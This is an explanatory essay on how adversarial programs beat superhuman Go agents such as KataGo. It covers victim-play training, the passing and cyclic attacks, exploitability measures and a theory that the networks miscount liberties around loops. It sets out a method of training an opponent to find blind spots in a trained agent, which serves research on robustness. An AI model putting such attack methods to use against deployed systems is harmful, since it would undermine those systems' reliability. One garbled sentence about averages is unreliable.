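# Why human experts seem robust to odd opponents and trained game-playing agents do not

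## The question, the game of Go and how trained players work

Go is a board game for two players, and since about 2017 computer programs have played it better than any person. The strongest programs learn by playing against themselves, and professionals now study with them. Yet researchers have built opponents that play Go badly by ordinary standards and still beat these programs nearly every time. Skilled people seldom seem to lose this way, and the reason is less obvious than it looks. The difference is one of robustness, which means how well a system does in its worst case as well as on average.

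The clearest case involves KataGo, a freely available Go program. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a second program solely to beat it. That program won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo, at a setting where the researchers estimated KataGo to be far stronger than the best human player. A Go novice on the research team then beat the second program by 36.5 points in one game and 65.5 in another. The team also ran it on a public Go server for a month, where it played more than 2,300 games and earned a rank of about 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

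We can infer fairly safely that KataGo outplays champions, because it beat ELF OpenGo, an earlier program that had won all 20 of its games against four professionals from the world's top 30. Yet KataGo loses to a novice that a champion would beat easily.

### The rules that matter here

Black and White take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid. Stones never move once placed. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group, and any empty point next to the group is one of its liberties. When the opponent fills the last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. A player may pass, and two passes in a row end the game. Each player scores the points they occupy or surround, White receives extra points (typically 7.5) for moving second, and the player with the higher score wins.

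A group is permanently safe if it encloses two separate empty spaces, which players call eyes. For example, suppose columns are lettered from the left and rows are numbered from the bottom, and Black has stones in the lower left corner at A2, B2, C2, D2 and D1. White surrounds them with stones at A3, B3, C3, D3, E2 and E1. Black's five stones form one group, and its only remaining liberties are A1, B1 and C1.

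Whether the black group survives now depends on who plays B1 first. If Black does, the group has two eyes, at A1 and C1. White cannot fill both at once, and a white stone in either eye would have no liberties and would capture nothing, so the group is permanently alive. If White does, Black can no longer make two eyes and the group is dead, which means White can capture it whenever necessary, provided the surrounding white stones are safe.

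Players usually leave dead stones where they are, because capturing them wastes moves. Much of the skill in Go is therefore knowing which groups are dead long before anyone removes them. Sometimes two neighbouring groups of opposite colours both lack two eyes, and each can survive only by capturing the other. In simple cases, the group with fewer liberties dies, and if the numbers are equal, the side to move wins. KataGo loses because it gets this general kind of judgement wrong. Its opponent induces it to build a large group that loops round and connects back to itself, then captures the loop.

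### How KataGo learns and how it picks a move

KataGo follows the design of AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned Go, chess and shogi through self-play, in which an agent trains by playing against copies of itself. *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go* (Wu, 2019) describes KataGo as starting from random moves and using no human games.

Its core is a neural network that takes in a board position. The policy network is the part that assigns a probability to each possible move, and the value network is the part that estimates the chance of winning. (In KataGo these are two output branches of a single network, but they do different jobs and it is easier to give them separate names.)

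KataGo normally chooses a move by running a tree search, which simulates sequences of moves, rather than simply playing the move its policy network rates highest. Each simulation, called a visit, starts at the current position and moves through positions already examined, favouring moves that the policy network rates highly and moves that have turned out well so far. It then adds one new position to the tree and records the value network's estimate of that position. When the search reaches its visit limit, KataGo generally plays the move it has visited most.

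More visits make KataGo much stronger. Wang and colleagues estimate that the version they attacked plays like a weak professional without search, ranks within the world's top 500 at 8 visits per move, and is superhuman beyond 128. The 97.3% result above was against KataGo using 4,096 visits per move.

Self-play turns this into a training loop. From the finished games KataGo keeps a large sample of positions, and each carries two labels: how the search divided its visits among the moves, and who eventually won. Training then adjusts the network to reduce this quantity:

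L = −c · Σ z(r) log ẑ(r) − Σ π(m) log π̂(m) + (a penalty on large weights)

In the first sum, r runs over win and loss, z marks the actual result and ẑ is the value network's prediction. In the second, m runs over the possible moves, π is the share of visits that the search gave each move, and π̂ is the policy network's probability for it. The constant c, which Wu set to 1.5, controls how much the game result counts. Search usually finds better moves than the policy network alone, so training the network to imitate the search improves it, which in turn improves the next round of search.

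Wu added further training targets, such as which player ends up owning each point. Final ownership shows the network which part of the board it misjudged, information it can barely get from a win or loss alone. Wu's main run produced 4.2 million games in 19 days. The later version that Wang and colleagues attacked was trained on about 57 million games.

Nearly all of this experience comes from games KataGo plays against itself. Wu mixed random noise into the policy network's suggestions so that the program would sometimes try moves it would otherwise ignore, but its opponent was still KataGo. Wu's run also tested each new network against the current one, and the new network took over only if it won at least 100 of 200 games. If neither copy ever plays towards some type of position, that type contributes almost nothing to L, however inaccurate the network's evaluations of it are.

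### Exploitability, and why a good record does not limit it

Game theory has an exact measure for how badly a strategy can go wrong. In a two-player game where one side's gain is the other's loss, perfect play guarantees each player a certain expected payoff whatever the opponent does. That amount is the value of the game for that player. A best response to a strategy is the counter-strategy that earns the most against it. Exploitability, in the form that *Quantifying Feature Importance of Games and Strategies via Shapley Values* (2023) gives, is the difference between the two:

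exploitability of σ₁ = max over σ₂ of u₂(σ₁, σ₂) − v₂*

Here σ₁ is the strategy we are examining, σ₂ ranges over the opponent's possible strategies, u₂ is the opponent's expected payoff, and v₂* is the value of the game for the opponent.

Rock-paper-scissors is a convenient example, with 1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for a tie. The value of the game is 0. Someone who picks each option a third of the time has an exploitability of 0, since no reply does better than break even. Someone who plays rock half the time and splits the rest evenly loses to constant paper by an average of 1/4 per round. Someone who always plays rock has an exploitability of 1, the maximum, but would still win every round against opponents who always play scissors.

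The town is the whole problem with average results. An average is a weighted sum over the opponents a player happens to meet. An opponent who turns up in one game out of a thousand can lower a win rate by at most a tenth of a percentage point, even by winning every time, and an opponent who never turns up cannot lower it at all. *Modular Discovery of General Game-Playing Algorithms with Large Language Models* (2026)

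 gives the same reason for measuring exploitability: tests against fixed opponents can reward brittle agents that feed on those opponents' quirks.

Timbers, Lockhart and colleagues (2020), in *Approximate Exploitability*, measured the gap in Leduc poker, a poker game small enough for exact calculation. They trained an agent with a standard learning method and matched it against a near-perfect strategy, to which it lost 0.72 units per game. A best response to the agent would have won about 2.39. A best response to a player choosing at random wins about 2.37, so by this measure the trained agent was slightly worse than a random player. There was no reason to think the agent was strong, but the match result alone gave little indication of how exploitable it was.

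Go has something like 10¹⁷² possible states, far too many to calculate an agent's exploitability exactly. Researchers instead train an adversarial policy, a strategy that learns to beat one particular agent, the victim, by legal play. The adversary need not be good at Go in general. Its win rate gives a lower bound on the victim's exploitability. If a win counts as 1 and a loss as 0, and the players take each colour equally often, the value of the game is 1/2 to each side. An adversary that wins 97.3% of its games therefore shows that the victim's exploitability is at least 0.473, out of a possible 0.5. A failed attack gives no upper bound, because a better attack might have worked.

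The measure is also crude because, as Timbers and colleagues point out, a strong chess player with one beatable line of play is exactly as exploitable as a player who always resigns. They suggest also looking at how hard the exploit is to learn. Wang and colleagues knew before they started that KataGo must have weak spots, since perfect Go is out of reach, but they expected self-play to have removed the easy ones. Training their adversary took about 14% of the computing power used to train KataGo, which is a lot, but much less than it would take to build a better Go player from scratch by the same methods.

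They also wanted to be sure that they had found a specific weakness and had not simply trained a stronger player, so they tested for non-transitivity, a pattern in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, as in rock-paper-scissors. Common rating systems can't represent such cycles because they give each player a single number. The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats the novice and the novice beats the adversary. This cycle includes one of the strongest Go players, although some theorists had argued that games like Go become more transitive as players improve, which would make cycles a problem for beginners.

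Such a weakness can arise from a shortcut feature, a cue that predicts the right answer in the training data but is not what makes the answer right. Suppose, for illustration, that large groups almost never died in self-play. A network that treated large groups as safe would then do nearly as well as one that tracked liberties, until an opponent took away all of a large group's liberties. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, suspect something similar in KataGo. They suggest that constant play against an identical opponent may leave the network with a way of judging groups that works until a group forms a loop.

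### Robust by human standards

Since no one can build a perfect Go player, Tseng and colleagues propose a lower standard based on human ability. They imagine an all-knowing observer who watches the program play and picks certain moments for a person of ordinary skill to take over. The program is human-robust if there are no moments at which that person, without hindsight, would consistently and intentionally get a substantially better outcome than the program would alone.

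The observer is needed because the alternatives set the wrong standard. A person who had to decide when to step in would need to foresee the program's blunders or else outplay it everywhere. With hindsight, they would know when to step in, but they would also know how the bad move turned out, which is more than ordinary skill provides. The term "ordinary skill" comes from patent law, and substituting amateurs, professionals or world champions gives weaker or stricter versions.

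"Consistently" rules out lucky guesses, and "intentionally" rules out good moves made for bad reasons. For example, some beginners rush to capture stones that are already dead, which wastes turns but can accidentally remove stones an adversary was going to use. As those beginners improve, they stop doing this and lose the protection. The meaning of "substantially better" depends on the setting, and for Go the researchers use the difference between losing and winning.

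The definition also applies only to a stated environment, which in Go means a set of opponents. Without that limit no program could meet it, because one can always imagine an overwhelmingly strong opponent that resigns the moment it detects human help. Tseng and colleagues consider opponents that someone could train with a reasonable amount of computing and the ability to run the victim's network on any position.

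None of the programs they tested, including a KataGo network from May 2024, met even the weakest version of the standard. They estimate that an amateur would defend against these attacks "virtually 100%" of the time, because they consider the right move elementary. Against the loop attack, for example, the defender can capture the stones trapped inside the loop before the loop itself is captured.

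This is a demanding test of programs, but the person takes the program's place for a few moves against an opponent trained on the program. The test does not measure how the person would fare against an opponent trained on that person.

### Three claims inside the puzzle

An odd opponent is one whose play is far from what a player has met in training or practice. The claim that human experts are robust to such opponents could mean at least three things: that people rarely meet them, that people cope when they do, or that nobody could build an opponent to exploit a particular person the way researchers have exploited KataGo. Each of these could be true while the others are false.

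The novice's victories are good but limited evidence of how people cope with odd opponents, because the adversary chose its moves in those games by simulating its opponent as KataGo with a single visit per move, not as a human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this, but conjecture that an accurate model of the human would not have helped much, because their adversaries transferred poorly even between different versions of KataGo. That seems right for an adversary already trained on KataGo, but it leaves open what would happen if the adversary were trained against a person. The adversary's training took about a million games against victims that never learned from their defeats, and no human could play that many games without learning from them.

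People rarely meet such opponents, so they can seem robust even if they aren't. KataGo came out in 2019, and enthusiasts and professionals used it heavily for about three years. As far as Wang and colleagues know, nobody exploited these weaknesses during that time. KataGo had a clean record against strange opponents until somebody trained a program to look for weaknesses, and a human champion's clean record is the same type of evidence.

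## How a weak player beats a superhuman Go program

The program that exposed KataGo's weakness is a small version of KataGo, trained in much the same way but on different games. Wang and colleagues used it to attack the strongest KataGo network that had a reliable rating at the time. Tseng and colleagues date that network to June 2022, and nearly everything below concerns it. KataGo's developer has since trained newer networks on positions from these attacks, with mixed results.

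### Training against a frozen opponent

In self-play, a network plays against itself, so both players improve together. Wang and colleagues instead trained an adversary against a fixed copy of KataGo, a procedure they call victim-play. The adversary learned only from positions where it was its turn to move. If it had also learned from KataGo's moves, it would have drifted towards imitating KataGo, and a perfect imitation would win only half its games against the original.

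The adversary plays by the same rules as any other player. Its only advantage is that it can run KataGo's network on any position and read the output. It cannot see the weights, the millions of numbers inside the network that training adjusts. KataGo's weights are public, but the researchers chose not to let the adversary see them, so the method should work on any program that an attacker can run but not inspect.

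The privilege matters most in the tree search. KataGo's ordinary search assumes that both sides judge positions the same way. When it is the searching player's turn in position x, the search goes on to whichever next position c has the largest value of

V(c) + α · π(c) · √(S(x) − 1) / (1 + S(c))

Here V(c) is the average evaluation of the positions examined from c onwards, π(c) is the policy network's probability for the move that leads to c, S counts the positions examined from a given point onwards, and α controls how strongly the search favours moves it has hardly tried. On the opponent's turns the search applies the same rule in reverse, so it looks for the replies that are worst for the searching player.

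The adversary uses this kind of formula only for its own turns. For KataGo's turns, it runs KataGo's policy network and picks a move at random according to the network's probabilities. Suppose, for illustration, that a trap wins unless the opponent finds one saving move, and that KataGo's network plays that move 5% of the time. An ordinary search would soon concentrate on the saving move and rate the trap as worthless. The adversary's search would give the trap about a 95% chance of winning, which is its actual chance against this opponent.

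The adversary's prediction of KataGo's moves is accurate only if KataGo plays without search. When KataGo searches, it plays better than the adversary predicts. Wang and colleagues also built a version that runs a complete KataGo search at each of KataGo's turns. This version predicts better, but it multiplies the adversary's computation by the number of visits KataGo gets, so they used it in only a few tests.

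The adversary's network started from random weights and is small, with about 1 million weights against KataGo's 47 million. A random player loses virtually every game to KataGo, so it can learn little from the results alone. The adversary could still improve because KataGo's extra training targets carry information even in a lost game, and because it trained on a curriculum, a sequence of opponents of rising strength. For the main attack, the first opponent was a very early KataGo network without search. Whenever the adversary won more than half its games, it moved on to a later network, eleven in all, ending with the one from June 2022. It then played that last network with increasing amounts of search, from 2 visits per move up to 131,072, and had to win 75% of its games to advance.

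### The passing attack

The first adversary, which the team made public in November 2022, played against KataGo with search turned off. Training it took the equivalent of about 20 days on one graphics processor, or 0.13% of the computing used to train KataGo. The adversary won 1,047 of 1,048 games.

The adversary won by getting KataGo to end the game too early. It builds a secure area in one corner and scatters stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo is so strong that those stones would normally be judged dead. KataGo passes, the adversary passes too, and the game ends. The computer then scores the board as it stands. An empty area counts for a player only if it touches no enemy stones, so KataGo gets nothing for large parts of the board that it controls, while the adversary gets its corner. The rules do remove some dead stones, but only from territory that its owner could keep even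 by passing for the rest of the game, and KataGo passes before making its territory that safe.

In a sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost in 247. After its last move, its value network always estimated its chance of winning at above 99.5%, and on average predicted a win by about 134 points. One move later, it lost by an average of 86 points.

Human players finish a game by agreeing which stones are dead, and under that convention KataGo would have won. A commenter on the discussion site LessWrong raised this objection in response to *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs*, but later added that the matter was less clear-cut than it had first seemed. Wang and colleagues answer that KataGo lost under rules it was trained on. Its training varied the rules from game to game, the version used in these matches was the most common, and the network receives the current rules as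 input. The team had also switched off the optional settings that make KataGo pass early, as people do, once a game looks settled.

The match was fair, but the passing attack is still a poor test of how well KataGo evaluates board positions, because its mistake was about when to stop playing. The attack was also simple to carry out. A crude program that played random moves around the edge of the board won 45% of its games against the same network when KataGo played Black without search.

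The team stopped the attack with a simple rule that forbade KataGo to pass while it had a legal move outside its own completely safe territory. The passing adversary then lost all 1,000 of its games, and the patched KataGo was about as strong as before, winning 456 of 1,000 games against the unpatched one. The rule did create a small weakness, because in some positions whichever side moves first is worse off, and a player that may not pass has to move. Another of the team's adversaries learned to set up those positions. Search also defended well against the passing attack, which stopped working once the unpatched KataGo had 32 visits per move.

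### The cyclic attack

The researchers then ran the same method on a KataGo patched against the passing trick, and the adversary found a much more serious weakness. After about 220 million training steps, it was beating a KataGo that played without search by surrounding one big group and leaving many single stones around it that KataGo could have captured at any time. KataGo did not react as the group ran out of liberties. This early attack almost never worked against a KataGo with 4,096 visits.

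From about 270 million steps, the adversary mostly attacked cyclic groups, the loops of stones that give the attack its name. Towards 500 million steps, it began to set its traps further ahead, so KataGo made its decisive mistake more moves before the capture. At that point the adversary started winning consistently against KataGo with search.

The finished adversary won all 1,048 games against the patched KataGo without search, and 95.7% of 1,052 games when KataGo used 4,096 visits per move. The 97.3% win rate in the previous section was against the unpatched KataGo, also at 4,096 visits, so the patch cannot have caused the vulnerability. The adversary still won 72% of its games when KataGo used ten million visits per move. These figures come from the version of the work presented at a machine learning conference in 2023. In January of that year, Wang and colleagues had reported a win rate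 of just over 77% at superhuman settings, with an adversary trained against opponents that used less search.

The attack took about 2,220 processor-days of computing, which Wang and colleagues estimated was 14% of what KataGo's training used. Tseng and colleagues later lowered the estimate to 10% because they included the extra search in the later stages of KataGo's training, which raised KataGo's total. The adversary needed fewer than 2% as many games as KataGo did. Most of its computing went into the end of the curriculum, where KataGo had to search at length before every move. The full training run wasn't necessary, since a version from about halfway through already won 94% of its games against the patched KataGo at 4,096 visits.

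### One game from start to finish

Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur Go player on the research team, annotated one of the adversary's typical wins on the project website's *Game analysis* page. KataGo played Black with the passing patch and 1,600 visits per move. The adversary, a slightly earlier version than the final one, played White.

The adversary played poor moves from the start. By move 9, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at over 90%. According to Pelrine, a human in a high-level match would also have had a large advantage from that position.

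At move 20 the adversary began a small group, four stones in a square, in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group was dead. Elsewhere the adversary played mostly on the second and third lines from the edge, which left the centre to KataGo. Pelrine suspects this helped the adversary later, because KataGo tends not to answer moves in areas where it is already strong.

KataGo's stones surrounded the square and connected into a ring. From move 74, the adversary brought its supposedly dead stones back into play and began to surround the ring from the outside, which took more than 100 moves. This left white stones in the middle, a black ring around them, and more white stones around the ring.

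KataGo could have saved the ring at any time before move 189 and would then have won by a huge margin. Pelrine marks one spot where a single black stone would have saved it, and thinks even someone who had played for only a few months might have found such a move. KataGo played elsewhere, and White's move 189 made the capture unavoidable. The adversary won 109 moves later, by 83.5 points.

A beginner would usually save the ring by capturing the stones inside it. Tseng and colleagues note that these stones have few liberties and cannot be defended. Capturing them turns the points they occupied into new liberties for the ring. Leaving dead stones on the board makes sense only while the stones around them are safe. Once White has sealed off the ring, Black has to capture the inner stones before White fills the ring's last liberties. This usually takes only simple counting, but KataGo gets it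 wrong, apparently because its network miscounts the liberties of a group that forms a loop.

In most of the games it lost, KataGo estimated its chance of winning at above 99% for most of the game, and the estimate then collapsed, often just one move before the capture. In some games the estimate swung back and forth. *Game analysis* describes one in which KataGo, with 4,096 visits, put its chances at 91% on move 248 and below 1% on move 250. The estimate was above 99% at move 254, below 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and below 1% at move 272. The adversary captured the ring on move 273. The adversary's estimates changed much more slowly and were less confident throughout.

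### A blind spot, not better play

The novice's win over the adversary is still the best evidence that the adversary isn't just a stronger player with an unfamiliar style. *Human games*, another page on the project's website, identifies the novice as Tony Wang, the study's lead author, who also beat the passing adversary twice, by more than 250 points each time.

Unlike a strong player, the adversary usually wins or loses by a lot, because it gives away most of the board to set up a single capture. The sample games in *Cyclic attack* include wins by more than 100 points against KataGo at 4,096 visits, but also a loss by 231.5. In another game, against KataGo at ten million visits, the adversary lost by 282.5 points on a board with 361 points.

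Unlike KataGo, the adversary gains little from more search. It did best with 128 to 600 visits, and more visits did not help and may have hurt. This would be expected if its strength comes from knowing one trick rather than from reading the game deeply.

As the adversary specialised in beating the strongest KataGo network, it also got worse against the very early network at the bottom of its curriculum. It often beat that network early in training, but its win rate later fell, though never to zero. In Pelrine's reading of the games, the early network was no better at recognising the trap, but it made many unnecessary defensive moves when it was ahead, and some of those happened to save the group. If the adversary had been getting better at Go in general, the weakest network should have been the easiest to beat.

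Pelrine also reviewed ten games that the adversary lost. In every one, the adversary had built a ring or was one stone short of it. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but it didn't and KataGo escaped. Some of these failures came from the adversary's crude model of its opponent. It predicted that KataGo would leave the ring undefended, so it delayed the capture, and KataGo's search then found the defence. In the other six games, KataGo broke out of the encirclement, though often with moves that a player would make anyway to tidy up a won game.

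### Other programs, and a person with no computer

A flaw found in only one network would be weak evidence about trained players in general, so Wang and colleagues ran their adversary, without further training, against two other superhuman programs. It won 8 of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1%) and 5 of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5%). Both programs searched heavily, running up to 40,000 and 80,000 simulations per move, respectively.

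These rates are low, but they are remarkable for a novice-level player, since even the best humans almost never beat such programs. The adversary was also at a disadvantage because its search still predicted KataGo's replies, while its actual opponents kept making different moves. The experiment shows that the other two programs share the weakness to some degree, but it can't show how severe the weakness is, because nobody had trained an adversary against either of them.

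A person can make adjustments that the adversary could not, and Pelrine's results are far more lopsided. *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* (Gleave, McLean and colleagues, 2023) calls the strategy simple and human-interpretable. Pelrine learned it by studying records of the adversary's games, and played without help from a computer. The plan was to place the inner group, let the program surround it, surround the program's stones in turn, and make the capture certain before the program reacted. Pelrine also had to hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game.

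On KGS, a public Go server, Pelrine won 14 of 15 games against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that was then the strongest program available there. That is a win rate of 93%, though with so few games the true rate could be as low as about 70%. The capture also worked in the game Pelrine lost, but the program had enough points elsewhere to win.

Pelrine then gave the same program a head start of three, five and nine stones, and won each time. A human professional with a nine-stone head start would beat any opponent, human or machine, virtually every time.

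Pelrine also beat KataGo and Leela Zero when each had 100,000 visits per move. The KataGo network in those games was a newer one that its developer had trained for a tournament, and it should have been at least as strong as the one the adversary trained against. Against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits, Pelrine won six of nine games. Other people have since used cyclic attacks to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai.

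The Financial Times placed Pelrine one level below the top amateur rank, so these games do not show that a novice could carry out the attack. But they do show that the attack is a general idea. If it had depended on an exact sequence of moves, or on an arrangement of stones only a computer could find, a person could not have learned it from game records and used it against programs the adversary had never trained against.

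### Why years of use did not reveal it

People who used KataGo during its first three years were unlikely to find the flaw, mainly because large cyclic groups are rare in normal play. Such a group forms when one side surrounds stones that the other side has apparently wasted. It becomes a problem only if the other side then spends about a hundred moves surrounding that group in turn, which nobody trying to play well does. In Pelrine's annotated game, the adversary was already losing badly by move 9 and needed another 180 moves to complete the trap. A human player in that position would normally have resigned, or at least tried something more sensible.

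The flaws people have found in Go programs tend to be ones that come up in ordinary games. One involves the ladder, a diagonal chase across the board in which one side keeps threatening to capture and the other keeps escaping by a single move. Beginners learn it early, but Go networks are bad at predicting how it will end, so KataGo's developer, David Wu, added a separate hand-written routine that works out ladders for the network. Networks also mishandled an opening known as the Flying Dagger. Wu added a large collection of its variations to the training, but both this fix and the ladder routine depended on somebody noticing the problem first.

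KataGo's users would have had trouble noticing this weakness even if a cyclic group, or ring of stones, had formed by accident. Many of them rely on KataGo's estimate of who is ahead, which is wrong when such a group is involved. According to *Adversarial policies in Go*, the project's overview page, the victim "remains confident of victory, even many moves after it has irreversibly lost". A player who failed to capture the ring would probably have seen nothing in KataGo's analysis to suggest a missed chance.

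Neither human play nor self-play gave players a reason to steer towards these positions. The adversary's training did, because it rewarded only beating KataGo. Even so, Tseng and colleagues report that the adversary made little progress for several hundred processor-days before it suddenly found a strategy that worked against heavy search. Wang and colleagues did not know about the weakness until the adversary found it.

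The trick spread quickly. Pelrine first beat KataGo in 2022, according to *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failures Modes* (2023), a summary from CHAI, a research centre at Berkeley. By 18 February 2023, after the Financial Times had run the story, members of a Go forum were discussing his 14 wins in 15 games in the thread *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI* (2023). The thread included links to the paper and the game records for anyone who wanted to try the trick.

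## The counting error behind the Go failure

David Wu, KataGo's developer, thinks the program misjudges loops because its network learned a way of counting liberties that gives the right total for almost every group in Go, but far too high a total when the group closes into a ring. Wu proposed this explanation in February 2023, writing as polytope, in comments on *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, a LessWrong post about the cyclic attack. It is the most detailed explanation anyone has offered, and several observations fit it well, but later experiments suggest that Wu overstated how much the type of network contributes to the error.

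### Counting by passing totals along

KataGo's network is convolutional. It processes the board in a long stack of layers, and at each layer every point on the board holds a list of numbers. The next layer computes new numbers for a point from the old numbers at that point and the eight points around it. Information therefore moves about one point per layer, which Wu compares to a game of telephone. (KataGo also computes some summaries of the whole board, but these do not show which stones connect to which.)

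A group can stretch across the board, so the network needs many layers to count its liberties. Wu suggests that it keeps running totals. At each stone, the network takes the total from the east, adds the liberties next to that stone, and passes the sum west. Another total travels from west to east, and enemy stones block both.

Here is an illustration with invented numbers. Take a chain of 24 black stones, numbered in order, and suppose that stones 2, 7, 12, 17 and 22 each touch one liberty that no other stone touches. The group has 5 liberties. Let ℓ(i) be the number of liberties next to stone i. Let A(i, t) be the total that has reached stone i from the lower-numbered side after t layers, and B(i, t) the total from the higher-numbered side. Both start at 0, and then:

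A(i, t+1) = A(i−1, t) + ℓ(i−1)

B(i, t+1) = B(i+1, t) + ℓ(i+1)

count at stone i = A(i, t) + B(i, t) + ℓ(i)

This works on an open chain. Stone 10 has no liberty of its own, so it adds the 2 it receives from one side (stones 2 and 7) to the 3 from the other (stones 12, 17 and 22) and gets 5. Stone 12 receives 2 from each side and adds its own liberty, which also makes 5. After 23 layers the count is 5 at every stone, and further layers don't change it.

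If the chain instead forms the outline of a 7-by-7 square, with stone 24 touching stone 1 and the same 5 liberties, the totals no longer have an end to stop at. After 24 layers, each total has gone all the way around, so every stone has received 5 from each side. The count at each stone is 10 plus the stone's own liberties, which gives 10 at stone 10 and 11 at stone 12. After 48 layers, those counts are 20 and 21, although the chain still has only 5 liberties.

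Stopping earlier can't fix this, because no fixed number of layers suits both shapes. After 12 layers, the count at stone 12 of the ring happens to be right, but the count at stone 1 of the open chain would include only 3 of the chain's 5 liberties. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked has 40 blocks of layers, enough for a total to travel all the way round a ring of this size.

A trained network's computation is surely messier than this, but it would err in the same direction. A ring with 5 liberties would look as if it had 10 or more, so it would seem to be winning any race to capture and to need no defense. KataGo plays as if its ring were safe in this way while the adversary is closing in.

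Small rings, such as the stones around a one-point eye, should cause no trouble. A few layers of the network are enough to cover the whole shape, and such rings appear in almost every game. The network also has to recognise them to determine whether a group has two eyes.

### Two versions of the same concept

Wu describes the problem as a choice between two concepts that a network could learn. One is the number of empty points next to the group. The other is a recursive sum that starts with the number of empty points next to a stone, then adds the same sum for each neighbouring stone of the same colour, without stepping straight back to the stone just counted. Wu's version also subtracts a correction when the group touches a nearby empty point from several sides, since the sum would otherwise count that point more than once.

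The sum and the set give the same answer for a group that branches like a tree. On a loop, the sum never finishes, because there is always another stone ahead. Keeping a record of every stone and point already visited, and skipping them the next time, fixes this. Programmers know the same mistake from code that follows connections without such a record. The set is mathematically neater, but the sum needs less memory, which Wu thinks is why training produced it.

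Training would push the network towards the more demanding concept only if the difference affected its results often enough. Wu estimates that fewer than 0.1% of games contain a large loop in a group that is not already safe for some other reason. In top professional play, a notable case occurs only every few years.

Under the training formula from the first section, such errors add little to the quantity that training reduces. Suppose one training position in 10,000 contains a dangerous loop, and in each of these the network gives the eventual winner a 1% chance of winning. Each such position then adds 1.5 × −log 0.01, or about 6.9, which comes to about 0.0007 when averaged over all positions. Almost any small improvement in ordinary positions would lower the average by more than that.

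Wu also had some indirect evidence that loops had been rare. About two months after KataGo's training began to include a few tenths of a percent of games starting from loop positions, its evaluations of many loops had changed dramatically. Wu argued that if such a small share was enough to start the learning, the share of games in which loops arose naturally must have been much smaller.

Wu was more than 70% confident in the broad explanation, that loops are hard for convolutional networks and that the networks encounter too few of them, even if the details turn out to be wrong. Wu was more cautious about the choice between the two concepts, calling it a hypothesis without explicit evidence.

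### Breaking the loop

*There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs* questions whether this fully explains the failure, because KataGo correctly solves simpler problems in which a group has liberties in its interior. Wu replied that KataGo's success on these problems supports the theory. KataGo handles surrounded groups and interior liberties correctly unless the surrounding stones link back to themselves, in which case it consistently fails.

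Wu had also edited many of the positions that KataGo misjudged, cutting the ring but keeping the inner group trapped so that the tactics stayed much the same. The misjudgement then went away, whether most of the ring's liberties were on the outside or shared with the inner group.

Wang and colleagues made similar comparisons with pairs of positions that differ as little as possible. They built one pair by hand and took another from a game between a team member and KataGo. In the second pair, changing the colour of one stone broke the loop. The change moved the score by at most one point and did not affect who was winning, which groups were alive, how many liberties they had or what the best next moves were. Many versions of KataGo still evaluated the two positions very differently.

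This is good evidence that the loop itself triggers the error, but it doesn't show that the network is double-counting. The network might instead be using a large loop as a shortcut, a sign that the group is safe. Breaking the loop would also remove that sign and change the evaluation in the same way. Separating the two explanations would require finding the count inside the network.

Wang and colleagues looked inside the attacked network, where each layer has 256 channels. A channel is a grid holding one number for every point on the board. They compared these numbers for the intact loop and the broken one. At layer 26, two or three channels differed across the entire board, and they found nothing comparable in earlier layers. The same channels stood out in the hand-built pair and differed less strongly in a pair where the looped group was safe anyway. As a check, the team made a similar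 small edit to a position where the loop was already broken and found no unusual change in those channels.

Nine successive versions of KataGo were also compared on the loop from the real game. The last two had trained on some loop positions, and they differed from the attacked network far more than the other versions did. The differences were small up to about layer 11 and became sharp from about layer 21. At layer 26, retraining had changed the same channels that changed when the loop was broken.

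These channels are related to loops, but the mistake may begin earlier. Wang and colleagues point out that layer 26 comes after the layers where the networks start to diverge, so the channels could be showing the effects of an earlier error. The channels also look more like a revised estimate of who is winning than a liberty count, which should appear on the stones of the group it describes. They changed everywhere on the board, and their sign depended on whose turn it was.

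### Which quantity goes wrong

A literal miscount of liberties is also a slightly odd explanation for KataGo's failure. *Inside the mind of a superhuman Go model*, a 2023 study of Leela Zero's network, notes that KataGo receives hand-made information about liberties as part of its input. Leela Zero receives only the positions of the stones and whose turn it is, yet Wu found, by feeding it test positions, that it also badly misjudges looped groups, as do the programs ELF OpenGo and MiniGo.

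In comments on the Leela Zero study, Wu gave a version of the theory that avoids this difficulty. A strong player cares less about literal liberties than about what Wu calls fighting liberties, the number of moves the opponent would realistically need to capture the group. Suppose a group has two liberties, one of them an eye, and the opponent must make a connecting move before playing on the other, because otherwise the stone played there could be captured at once. The opponent then needs three moves to capture the group, so it has three fighting liberties. The number can also depend on which enemy group the group is racing against. A network would probably track something like this, and it could still add up the parts wrongly around a loop even if it counted the literal liberties correctly.

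Wu suspects that the network makes the same error when counting eyes, and recommends that researchers investigate eye counting first. If the network counted one eye twice around a loop, a doomed group would look permanently safe. Overcounting liberties has less predictable effects, because the importance of liberties depends on the groups nearby.

Some of the failures don't involve proper loops. Wang and colleagues report that their adversary's early attack, which search defeated, usually targeted large groups that were not loops. KataGo also appears to treat a ring with one stone missing as a ring. And one of the later adversaries that Tseng and colleagues trained builds loops that include bamboo joints, which are two pairs of stones with a gap between them. The opponent normally cannot separate the pairs, because blocking one of the two connections across the gap leaves the other. This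 suggests that the error depends on whether the network treats the stones as connected, not on whether they physically touch. That fits the theory easily enough, but the early captures are harder to explain. They suggest that the network was unreliable on large groups in general, and that loops were the case where search did not correct the problem. Wu has said something similar about Leela Zero, which in earlier tests sometimes failed to detect that a large group was one move from capture. Wu took this as a sign that such networks accumulate rules of thumb that nearly always work.

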